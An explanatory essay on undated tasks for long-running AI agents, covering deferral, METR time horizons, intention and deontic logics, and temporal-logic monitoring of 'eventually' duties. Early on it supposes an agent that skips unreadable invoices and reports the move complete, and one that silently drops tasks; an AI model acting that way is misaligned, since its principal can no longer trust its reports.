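# Deadlines, deferral and open-ended obligations in long-horizon AI agents

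## What it means for an agent's task to have no deadline

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing actions over many steps. Most agents today are language models that use tools to read files, send messages and run programs, and they look at the results before choosing the next step. Many of the tasks people give them have no deadline. These tasks still have to be done at some point, so an agent that works for hours or weeks needs a way to decide when to start them and when they are finished.

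Suppose the office manager at a small firm asks an AI agent to "move the old invoices to the new archive when you get a chance". There are about four thousand invoices, and a clerk would need about a minute to open, date, file and check each one. Meanwhile, other requests arrive every day, each with a deadline, such as a quote by noon, train tickets by Thursday or payroll figures by the end of the month.

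An agent may never start a task that has no deadline. If it sorts its list by due date, undated items such as the invoices go to the bottom. If it can clear twenty requests a day and twenty new dated ones arrive each day, it will never reach the invoices. If only eighteen arrived, it would reach them the same afternoon. The agent never refuses the job, and it could truthfully report every evening that the invoices are still on its list.

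The agent could also start the task and never finish it. It moves all four thousand items overnight, compares the copies with the originals, corrects a handful with the wrong year, and then compares everything again in case the corrections broke something. There is always some reason to check again, because each pass has a small chance of finding an error.

The agent can also appear to succeed when it has failed. With no deadline, it gives itself an hour. After fifty minutes, a thousand invoices remain, many of them in faded print, so it skips the ones it cannot read quickly and reports that the move is complete.

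The firm, or the manager speaking for it, is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent works for. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a clock, and limits on time or spending. A language model produces text only when a program calls it, so an agent that plans to "come back to the invoices tomorrow" will do so only if the harness calls the model again tomorrow and supplies a memory that still includes the task. When an agent fails to return to a task, the cause may be a missing harness setting rather than a lack of persistence in the model.

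### Real deadlines, arbitrary deadlines and duties without a date

A real deadline is a time after which the finished job is worth much less to the principal because of facts in the world. If the company that hosts the old archive will switch off its servers on 31 March, then 31 March is a real deadline for the invoices, even if nobody has told the agent. An arbitrary deadline is a time limit, set by a person or by the agent, that does not reflect when the result loses value. The agent's one-hour limit was arbitrary, and "by Friday" is too if the manager chose Friday only because the week ends then.

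An arbitrary deadline can still stop a job from drifting, and a principal is entitled to set one without giving reasons. But when time runs short, an agent should treat real and arbitrary deadlines differently. Ten minutes before the servers shut down, the agent should save the invoices it can read and tell the manager which ones it left behind. When an hour-long limit it set itself runs out, nothing happens to *v*, so it should carry on.

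Many jobs without a deadline lose value gradually as they are delayed, with no sudden drop. While the invoices sit in two places, for example, someone has to search twice whenever a supplier queries a bill, so *v* slopes gently downward. An agent that takes "no deadline" to mean that delay does no harm has misjudged its principal's interests.

The manager's request creates an open-ended obligation, which is a duty to bring something about, with no deadline. Computer scientists would call this a liveness property, and "never delete an invoice" a safety property. A standing duty, such as watching an inbox for complaints from suppliers, is a duty to maintain a state of affairs, and it has no natural end.

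The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes a matching distinction in its section *Planning Horizon*. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of steps, but the number isn't fixed in advance. For example, an agent travelling to some location may not know how many steps the trip will take, but it doesn't plan for what comes after arrival. An infinite-horizon planner plans to keep going forever. The textbook's example is the module that keeps a legged robot upright, which can't stop once the robot is steady because the robot would fall over. Moving the invoices is an indefinite-horizon task, and watching the inbox is an infinite-horizon one. The agent that rechecks the archive every night is treating the invoice task as if it had an infinite horizon. An agent that reads the inbox once and marks the task done has made the opposite mistake.

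### Deferral and the things that resemble it

Deferral is choosing not to act on a task now while still intending to do it. This can be the right choice, as when an agent puts off invoices at eleven because a quote is due at noon. Indefinite deferral is deferral repeated at every opportunity, so that the task never gets done. It can happen even when each deferral is defensible at the time.

Procrastination is deferral that is unreasonable given the agent's own aims. For an AI agent, these can simply be the goals that its instructions give it and that its other choices show it pursuing. If an agent has invoices on its list and a free afternoon, knows of no reason to wait, and still leaves the invoices for tomorrow, it is procrastinating, whether or not machines have desires.

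Procrastination and indefinite deferral can occur separately. An agent that idles through three free afternoons and moves the invoices on the fourth has procrastinated, but it has not deferred the task indefinitely. A hospital's agent, on the other hand, might never tidy a folder of old newsletters because urgent referrals fill every hour it has. It defers the newsletters indefinitely without procrastinating, and it may be right to do so, since by its own aims the referrals should come first each time.

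An archive can sit untouched for several reasons that look the same from outside, and deferral is only one of them. Suppose the new archive's import tool garbles dates and its maker has promised a repair on Thursday. An agent that waits until Thursday is, strictly speaking, deferring, since it has chosen not to act yet and still means to. But the wait is justified because the promised repair makes acting later better than acting now, and it also indicates when the waiting should end. If Thursday passes without a repair, the agent needs a new reason to wait, or it needs to ask.

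Forgetting a task, unlike deferring it, involves no choice. An agent that runs for weeks accumulates more text than its model can take in at once, and a harness may deal with this by replacing old messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out the manager's remark about the invoices, the agent won't know on Wednesday that the job exists.

An agent abandons a task when it stops intending to do it. For example, an agent moving old scans to a new archive might discover that the archive rejects their file format, conclude that the move is impossible, and strike it off the list. That may be a sound decision, provided the agent tells the manager, who would otherwise keep counting on the job being done.

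These cases need different fixes. Better notes prevent forgetting, and a duty to report catches silent abandonment. An agent that remembers the invoices and intends to move them, but writes "later" beside them every morning, needs a rule about when to act, because neither of the other fixes addresses deferral.

### Deadlines and budgets

A deadline is the date by which a task must be finished, while a budget limits the working time, money or tokens used on it. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by them. People blur deadlines and budgets in ordinary speech, as in "I gave it an hour." An agent told to finish by Friday may work for four minutes or forty hours, and an agent told only to spend no more than an hour may start at any time.

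A budget therefore cannot make an agent start a task. If an agent has a budget of one hour for the invoices and a full list of requests with deadlines, it can stay within that budget by never starting on the invoices. A distant deadline does little to prevent endless checking. If an agent must finish by 31 March and has moved every invoice by 3 January, it can keep comparing copies for another twelve weeks and still be on time.

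Calendar time and working time also pass at different rates. Ten copies of the agent working side by side use an hour of working time in six minutes. An agent that waits overnight for a colleague to grant it access to the archive uses a whole night of calendar time but hardly any tokens. A budget set in clock time becomes a deadline once the work begins, since an hour that starts at two o'clock ends at three. This is how the agent that allowed itself an hour ended up rushing to meet a deadline that mattered to no one. Whether it could tell how much of the hour was left depends partly on whether its harness gave it a clock.

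### Why the question is practical now

When AI systems could manage only jobs of a few minutes, it mattered little whether a task had a deadline. A person asked, the system answered, and the person decided what came next. The usual measure of how far agents have moved beyond that is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task in human time, the fitted chance of success has the form

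*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log *t*)))

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated for each agent. The 50% horizon is the length at which *p* equals one half, which is e^(*a*/*b*). The 80% horizon is the length at which *p* equals 0.8, and it is always shorter.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

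Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated that agents' measured time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimate for its successor in February was about twelve. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

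The exact lengths are uncertain. The February estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

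The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled human, though readers often take it for the length of time an agent can run on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 12-hour task in less than two and a half hours. An agent can also run for a long time without doing any long task, such as when it watches an inbox for a year, a job that takes a person a few seconds at a time.

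Moving the four thousand invoices to the archive would take a clerk about 67 hours at a minute each, more than five times the February estimate. But METR's horizon counts only coherent units of work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, moving the invoices is a one-minute task, and an agent that leaves it undone for three months has probably not found it too difficult.

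METR's test would not reveal this weakness, because the agent works on a single well-specified task, up to a limit on time and tokens. No competing requests arrive, so the agent has nothing to put off. METR (2026) also cautioned in January that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most human tasks that last for months require collaboration.

Work without a deadline becomes a pressing matter as agents take on longer tasks. A person who can delegate a day or more of skilled work has less reason to check in every ten minutes, so the agent takes over decisions about when to start, check and stop. Larger projects involve more of these decisions. Cotra argues that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones: debugging one failing test is hard to divide, but a month-long software project splits fairly well into separate pieces, which a manager agent might assign to other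 agents. If such a project has a deadline, it applies to the whole project, and most of the pieces will have no date of their own unless someone sets one.

There is some reason to doubt that an agent that is good at a task will also be good at deciding when to start or stop it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the November results, in which models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. An agent with a long list of undated tasks faces small questions of this harder kind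 many times a day, such as whether to check the invoices a fourth time or whether to start a task on a quiet Tuesday.

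## When an undated obligation counts as broken

Suppose the agent at the small firm leaves the invoices where they are for a year, and the manager complains. The agent could defend itself with a short argument:

1. The agent's duty is to move the invoices at some time, since the manager named no date.
2. An agent breaks such a duty only when it has not done the job and can no longer do it.
3. On every day of the year, the agent could still have moved the invoices later.

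The agent therefore did not break its duty on any day of the year. The same argument would hold after ten years, so an agent that relied on it could put the job off forever without ever breaking its duty.

Some compliance-checking software works this way. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) describes a framework in which a program compares a record of actions with a list of obligations. An obligation counts as violated if it applies, the record contains no matching action, and its deadline has passed. An obligation with no defined deadline never counts as violated and never expires. A manager who ran this check every evening would see the invoices listed as outstanding but never as overdue.

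### Testing the premises

A manager who asks an agent to do something "when you get a chance" usually expects the agent to do it once it has free time. If the agent has three free afternoons in a row and still hasn't done the task, the manager can reasonably complain. The request therefore has a time limit, but a rough one, and nobody could name the day on which a reasonable delay became too long.

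The agent may also lose the chance to move the invoices, because the host may switch off the old servers or the firm may close. If the agent knows which opportunity is its last, it can't defend passing it up by saying it can move them later. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* gives the example of someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. The shopper may walk past the first six but must then stop at the seventh. An agent with an undated task usually doesn't know how many opportunities it has left.

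The agent can still estimate the risk of delay. If the old archive has a 1% chance of becoming unreadable each day, the chance that it survives *n* days is 0.99^*n*. A delay of one day carries a 1% risk of losing the invoices, and a delay of ninety days carries a risk of about 60%.

A job can become impossible without the agent being at fault, though. Suppose the archive fails without warning the day after the manager's request. The agent can no longer do the job, but nobody would blame it for having dealt with an urgent quote first. If the archive fails after two hundred quiet days, the agent is to blame. The failure is the same in both cases, so any blame must depend on how the agent used the time before it.

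If an undated obligation counts as broken only once the job is impossible, an agent can idle until it is shut down for good without ever breaking the obligation. Suppose the firm switches the agent off permanently in June. In May the agent could still have done the job, so the obligation was unbroken, and after the shutdown there is no agent left to break it.

Another premise of the argument is that an agent that breaks a duty must do so on a particular day. An agent that runs forever and never moves the invoices is a counterexample. It breaks its duty even though the job is still open every day, so the failure is a property of its whole history rather than of any one day. The "eventually" operator of temporal logic formalizes this. The distinction is little help to the manager, who sees only the days so far and wants to know whether to complain on a given day.

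### Cohen and Levesque on when an agent may give up

One place to look for the fault is in the agent's intentions. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their theory rests on the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ when three things hold:

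- CHOOSE(*x*, LATER φ): the agent has chosen that φ, which is not yet true, will become true.
- BEL(*x*, ¬φ): the agent believes that φ is not true now.
- BEFORE(BEL(*x*, φ) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER φ)): before giving up its choice, the agent must come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Here φ is "the invoices are in the new archive". An intention to act is then a special kind of persistent goal, in which the agent is committed to having done the action just after believing it was about to do it.

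*GROVE*, Leask's thesis on how agents should revise their intentions, illustrates both grounds for giving up with a rover collecting rocks on Mars. The rover should drop its plan to pick up a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder. It should also stop trying to put a rock in the collection bin if the rock has already fallen in by accident. Cohen and Levesque later added another ground, that the agent's reason for adopting the goal no longer holds. If the firm decides to keep the old archive after all, the agent can forget about the invoices.

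An agent can meet all these conditions while deferring forever. Every morning it chooses to move the invoices later, knows that they are still in the old archive, and has not given up.

Cohen and Levesque ruled this out by assuming that agents do not hold on to such goals forever, and they used that assumption to prove that persistent goals come true under certain conditions. By the assumption, the agent will eventually drop its goal, which it may do only if it believes the job is done or impossible. If it never comes to believe the job is impossible, it must come to believe the job is done, and if its beliefs on the matter are reliable, the job is done. Without the assumption, the proof fails at the first step, and the theory explains when an agent may stop intending something but gives no reason to expect that the agent will ever do it.

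Creel and colleagues recount an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that, even with the assumption, the agent need not do anything for its goal to come true. The invoices are guaranteed to arrive in the new archive at some point, because otherwise the agent would keep its goal forever, which the assumption forbids. Creel and colleagues repaired the theory by also forbidding the agent to put off acting forever. In their version, an agent with a persistent goal must at some time form an intention to act at once, with a plan it believes will work, unless it first comes to believe that the goal is impossible.

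This ties success to the agent's own actions, but "at some time" still sets no time limit. On Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent that abandons the invoices without good grounds is at fault on the day it does so, while one that keeps deferring them breaches only an assumption about its entire future. In an earlier master's thesis of the same title, Creel (2005) notes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for people who design agents, not as a logic for agents to reason with. That seems the right way to read the assumption. A designer can try to build an agent that satisfies it, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to act today, because waiting another day never breaches it.

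Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, also argued that the grounds for giving up are too strict. Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He still thinks the trip is possible and still wants a place in the history books, so under the theory he must carry on. Letting agents drop any intention that has become too burdensome would force them to reweigh every intention at every moment, which is the work intentions were meant to spare them. Singh proposed measuring commitment by the effort an agent is willing to spend, with no need to reconsider until it has spent that much or run out of easy and safe ways to try. This works well against endless checking but doesn't help with an agent that never starts on the invoices, since that agent spends no effort and never reaches the point of reconsidering.

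The most serious objection is that intentions do not bind an agent at all. Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that rationality does not require anyone to persist with an intention for the future. Someone who judges several holiday destinations equally good may settle on Paris and then, before buying a ticket, settle on somewhere else. Any fault lies in acting against one's judgment about what one ought to do. This view fits the invoice case rather well, because the manager cares whether the agent moves the invoices, and an agent that quietly stopped intending to move them would still owe the manager the work.

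### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire, which is where the "BDI" comes from. They wrote the ban on endless deferral as an axiom:

INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

In words, an agent eventually drops each of its intentions, however events turn out. They then compared three strategies for deciding when to drop one. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up if success is no longer one of its goals. If the agent takes its goals from the manager, the strategies apply to the invoices as follows.

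| What the agent believes | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has moved every invoice | May drop the task | May drop the task | May drop the task |
| The new archive will never accept the files | Keeps the task | May drop the task | May drop the task |
| The manager no longer wants the move | Keeps the task | Keeps the task | May drop the task |
| The task is open, possible and still wanted | Keeps the task | Keeps the task | Keeps the task |

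Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that whatever it intends is possible. When the archive rejects the files, a blindly committed agent must therefore keep believing, against the evidence, that the move can succeed. A single-minded agent accepts the evidence but ignores its principal's changes of mind. Open-minded commitment suits an assistant best, as long as the agent does not drop the goal for reasons of its own.

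None of the strategies makes the agent move the invoices while the task is open, possible and still wanted. An agent can follow any of them and keep its intention forever, and only the axiom rules this out. Rao and Georgeff proved that, with the axiom, a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. A single-minded agent will too if it keeps believing success is possible until then, and so will an open-minded agent if it keeps the goal until then.

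That belief may be false. An agent that skips the faded invoices but sincerely concludes that it has finished still satisfies the theorem. Only an agent whose beliefs are true is sure to have done the job. The axiom also fits standing duties badly, because it would require the agent that watches the inbox for complaints to stop eventually, though Rao and Georgeff note that the axiom could be restricted to actions.

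On this account, an agent is at fault when it drops a task that its strategy requires it to keep. A blindly committed agent has the most ways to go wrong, and an open-minded agent the fewest. Rao and Georgeff themselves raise the best objection, which is that their first theorems do not use the link between intending and acting, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They then proved a version for agents that perform only intended actions and do not lose their beliefs. This version covers an agent that forgets the invoices, but it still depends on the axiom against deferral.

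### What deontic logic says about a missed date

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, describes what an agent must do regardless of what it intends, so it may seem a better place to look for the moment of breach. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) covers obligations with time limits. *Meeting the Deadline* (Dignum, Broersen and colleagues), a companion paper by the same four researchers, sets out the main choices. It uses O*ₐ*(ρ ≤ δ) for the obligation of agent *a* to achieve ρ before δ occurs. The deadline δ is a condition that becomes true, such as "the servers go off", so it need not be a calendar date.

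Under their simple definition, an agent is obliged to achieve ρ by the deadline δ if, in every possible future where δ occurs before the agent has achieved ρ, there is a violation at that moment. Awkwardly, this makes anything the agent is going to do anyway an obligation. If an agent is going to tidy a folder of newsletters anyway, no possible future contains a missed deadline, so the definition is satisfied and the agent has an obligation to tidy them.

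A stricter definition avoids this by requiring δ to occur in every future and allowing no violation before then. If the agent achieves ρ in time, no violation follows. Otherwise, the violation begins when δ occurs and lasts forever.

Missing a deadline ends some duties but not others. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is useless once submissions have closed, with a traffic fine, which the driver still has to pay after the due date. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) calls duties like the fine perdurant. In its example, a supplier that fails to acknowledge a customer's complaint within a set time has committed a violation and must still acknowledge the complaint. The invoices are like the fine if their deadline is arbitrary, and like the conference paper if the deadline is the shutdown of the old servers.

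A duty may not last from one day to the next, even before any deadline has passed. *Governing Governance* (2017) stipulates that an obligation holds until the agent fulfils or violates it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which concerns autonomous vehicles, instead derives an agent's obligations at each moment from the best histories still open to it, which can change after a poor choice. On this account, an agent that ought to do something eventually, but doesn't do it now, can cease to have that obligation even if it could still do it at the next moment. An agent's duty today to move the invoices therefore does not guarantee that it will have the same duty tomorrow, and a designer who wants the duty to persist should specify that.

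A duty with no deadline is the hardest case for this approach. Dignum and colleagues represent it by a deadline condition that can never become true, and they consider three readings:

- There is no such obligation.
- The obligation always holds, but has no force, because no moment ever comes for checking it.
- The agent must still comply at some time, perhaps arbitrarily far in the future.

The last reading is closest to what the manager wants. But the simple definition makes an undated obligation empty, and the stricter one rules it out. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) likewise defines an obligation so that its deadline must eventually arrive.

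The manager's question therefore has a clear answer only when there is a deadline. An agent that idles for weeks before a 31 March deadline does nothing wrong until that day, and an agent with no deadline can idle forever without doing anything wrong. This matters in practice because further duties often depend on a violation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) describes compensatory obligations, which come into force when an agent violates another obligation, such as a duty to pay for the damage that lateness causes. If the agent never counts as late, that duty never begins.

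Since δ can be any condition, a manager could ask for the invoices "before the end of your next free afternoon". This would fix when the obligation is broken without naming a date. But someone has to choose the condition, and the obligation then has a deadline.

### Tenenbaum and Raffman: fault without a faulty moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that there may be no single moment at which someone goes wrong. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A person wears a device that gives her an electric shock, and a dial with many settings controls its strength. Each time she turns the dial up by one, she receives $100,000, and she can never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so one more turn always seems worth taking. But at the highest settings she is in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to be free of it, so she should stop somewhere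 before then.

Putting off the invoices has the same structure. One more day of delay does the firm almost no harm, but a year of daily delays leaves the manager with two archives.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that this is typical of what they call vague projects. Someone writing a book has to work on it many times, but no particular session is necessary. The writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish writing the book, but if they chose the newspaper every time it seemed preferable, the book would never be written. Moving the invoices has a definite finishing point, when all four thousand files are in the new archive, but the acceptable time for moving them is vague in this way.

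Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is to judge an agent from two perspectives. From the extended perspective, the agent's actions over the whole period must add up to completing the project acceptably. From the punctate perspective, which concerns a single moment, having the project makes it permissible for the agent to work on it, even if something else would be better when that moment is considered in isolation. An agent can therefore act irrationally over three months without doing anything irrational on any one day. They call this top-down irrationality.

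The permission matters for an AI agent because one that always picks the most valuable item on its list may never reach the invoices. It needs to be free to choose them on some days even when another item is more valuable. On this view, the manager can rightly complain if they are still undone after a year, and the agent cannot defend itself by saying that no particular day can be identified as the wrong one.

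Defenders of standard decision theory reply that there was a wrong day, but it is hard to see. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting Quinn's subject try the settings in random order and describe each one. She might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. That difference is evidence of more pain, so at some setting the extra money stops being worth it. By the same reasoning, on some day the expected harm of leaving the invoices would first exceed the value of whatever else the agent could do.

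Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the case of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If the smoker's preferences are stable, every choice is identical, and standard theory appears to allow only smoking always or never. Similarly, if the archive has a 1% chance of failing each day and the agent's other work is equally valuable every day, an agent that is right to wait today is right to wait every day. In a real office the other work varies, and waiting may no longer be right on a quiet afternoon, but an agent whose task list is always full cannot count on having one.

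Another response is to make a plan and keep to it. Michael Bratman, whose work on intention informs much of the research above, argues that Quinn's subject should decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25. If she breaks that plan, she has little reason to expect she will keep a later one. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is not irrational for her to go on to setting 26 and stop there, because 26 is also acceptable and a rational person can stop before the end. An agent that planned to move the invoices on Thursday and moved them on Friday has likewise done no harm. But Bratman's worry is about what an agent will do after breaking its first plan, and only testing can show whether a particular AI agent would move the invoices on Friday or keep postponing them.

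The best objection to Tenenbaum and Raffman is that they give an agent no way to decide when to act. They accept that there may be no procedure that settles what to do in every case, but they say that people manage without one. For example, someone who stops writing an important memo to browse the web usually returns to it with enough time to finish. That may be true of people with good habits, but it doesn't much help someone designing an agent.

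Whether an agent has broken an undated obligation also depends on what it remembers. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac version of Quinn's subject, who forgets the earlier turns of the dial, believes an accidental injury is causing his pain, and has no reason to expect further offers. He accepts the money every time and ends up in agony, yet each choice seems reasonable given what he knows. An AI agent is in much the same position if its harness shows it a new list each morning with no record of how often it has deferred each item. For two hundred mornings in a row, it may have a good reason to leave the invoices until tomorrow, and the fault then lies with whoever left out the record.

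## What "eventually" promises in temporal logic

An agent that runs forever and never moves the invoices breaks its duty, but not on any particular day. Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes this idea precise. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models.

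LTL formulas describe traces, which are endless sequences of states, one per step. Each state records which statements are true at that step, such as "a supplier's complaint arrives" or "the invoices are in the new archive". A step can be a tool call, a second or a day. If *p* and *q* stand for such statements, the main operators work as follows.

| Formula | Name | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
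| X *p* | next | *p* is true at step *i* + 1 |
| F *p* | eventually ("finally") | *p* is true at step *i* or at some later step |
| G *p* | always ("globally") | *p* is true at step *i* and at every later step |
| *p* U *q* | until | *q* is true at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and *p* is true at every step from *i* to *j* − 1 |

The manager's request becomes F moved, and "never delete an invoice" becomes G ¬deleted, where ¬ means "not". Formulas can nest. G F report means that at every step another report is still to come, so the reports never end.

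"Until" is stricter in temporal logic than it sounds. The formula online U moved is true only if the agent eventually moves the invoices and the old archive stays online until then. Logicians also use a weaker version, written W, which is true even if the invoices are never moved, provided the archive stays online forever. "Don't touch the old archive until you have made a backup" usually has this weaker meaning, so an agent that never makes a backup still complies if it never touches the archive.

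### Why a monitor cannot catch a broken "eventually"

If a trace breaks a safety property, it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the breach. For example, once an agent has deleted an invoice, it has permanently broken G ¬deleted. A liveness property is one that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For instance, online U moved combines "the archive never goes offline before the move" with "the move happens".

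F *p* is a liveness property, and the proof is short:

1. Take any finite record in which *p* has not yet been true. It may cover a day or a century.
2. Add one more step at which *p* is true, and continue in any way at all.
3. The resulting trace satisfies F *p*, because *p* is true at one of its steps.
4. The record was therefore compatible with F *p*, and nobody who had seen only that record could truthfully report a breach.

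If *p* has already been true, the trace satisfies F *p* however it continues. So no finite record violates F *p*.

This limits what a monitor can do. A monitor is a program that watches a system step by step and returns a verdict of true, false or inconclusive. For F moved, the verdict is inconclusive until the agent moves the invoices and true from then on, so it is never false.

The proof assumes that *p* always remains possible and that the monitor has only the record to go on. A monitor that also has information about how the system works can do better. In *Runtime Verification* (2026), Bollig gives the example of a system that repeats one signal for a while, sends either *r* or *e* once, and then goes back to the first signal forever. An observer who knows this pattern and sees *r* can conclude that *e* will never come. Similarly, the length of the wait alone doesn't prove that the invoice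 task will never be done, but a monitor with information that the harness had erased the task from the agent's memory and that nobody would restore it could alert the manager at once.

### A service that gets worse forever

Standing duties are harder still to monitor. Suppose the agent must answer every complaint that suppliers send:

G(request → F reply)

This formula means that whenever a request arrives, a reply follows at that step or later. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that a monitor's verdict on it is always inconclusive. After any finite record, the future might contain nothing but requests, which would make the formula false, or nothing but replies, which would make it true. For the formula F moved, a monitor can at least confirm success.

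The formula also permits very poor service. Suppose the agent answers the first complaint after one day, the second after two days, and so on, and a new complaint arrives the day after each reply. The first four complaints arrive on days 0, 2, 5 and 9, and the replies go out on days 1, 4, 8 and 13. Complaint number *n* arrives on day (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 and waits *n* days. The 26th complaint arrives near the end of the first year and waits 26 days, and the hundredth arrives almost fourteen years in and waits a hundred days.

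This trace satisfies the formula because every complaint gets a reply. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018) point out in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* that the formula holds even if waiting times diverge to infinity, which is rarely what anyone wants. Logicians have proposed several repairs, and each treats the agent with the growing waits differently.

### Naming a number

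The simplest repair is to set a time limit. Metric temporal logic attaches an interval of time to each operator, so that F≤10 reply means "a reply within ten days". The duty becomes:

G(request → F≤10 reply)

The agent keeps to this limit for its first ten complaints. The eleventh arrives on day 65, and when day 75 ends without a reply, a monitor can report a breach. The limit has turned a liveness property into a safety property, because a finite record can now show that the agent is late. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a way of tracking such duties that records a maximum waiting time for each one. This maximum is inactive if a duty has no upper limit.

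However, someone has to choose the limit. If it were thirty days instead of ten, the same agent would not be late until day 525.

A limit can also make a duty impossible to fulfil. Suppose the agent may reply only after a colleague approves the wording, and the colleague always approves eventually but may take any length of time. The agent can satisfy G(request → F reply) by sending each reply as soon as the approval comes. But it cannot guarantee a reply within ten days or any other fixed period. The manager could measure the limit from the approval instead, with G(approval → F≤1 reply), but then nothing limits how long the supplier waits.

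The limit in a metric formula must also be a constant, which is awkward when each request has its own deadline. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) addresses this in a system where the time allowed for a decision depends on data in the request. The system calculates the deadline when the request arrives and stores it with the request, so the monitor only has to compare two times. An office agent could do the same with "reply before the supplier's next delivery" if it looks up the delivery date at the start.

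No algorithm can decide, for every formula of full metric temporal logic, whether some infinite timed trace satisfies it. Restricted versions of the logic avoid this problem.

### Requiring a bound without naming it

Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some number of steps", without knowing the number. They introduced Prompt-LTL to express this. It adds an operator called "prompt eventually", written F_P, to LTL. For a trace *w*, a step *i* and a bound *k*, its definition is:

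(*w*, *i*, *k*) ⊨ F_P φ if and only if (*w*, *j*, *k*) ⊨ φ for some *j* with *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *i* + *k*

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and the other operators keep their usual meanings. Kupferman and colleagues count a system as satisfying a formula if a single number *k* works for every request in every possible run.

The agent whose waits keep growing does not satisfy G(request → F_P reply), because for any fixed bound of *k* days, complaint number *k* + 1 waits *k* + 1 days.

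A system can fail to keep within any fixed bound even if none of its runs gets worse over time. Tible, Oualhadj and Varacca (2022), in *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas*, give an example that translates easily to an agent with two projects, which works on one each day and may switch whenever it likes. In any endless run, it returns to at least one project infinitely often. But for any *k*, it could alternate between the projects every *k* + 1 days, so that each repeatedly goes more than *k* days without attention. The gaps in that run never grow, but no single bound covers all the runs the agent might produce.

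Acting at random doesn't help either. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin every morning and moves the invoices the first time it lands heads. The agent will eventually move them with probability 1. But the chance that it is still waiting after *k* mornings is 1 in 2^*k*, which is never zero, so no bound on the wait is certain to hold.

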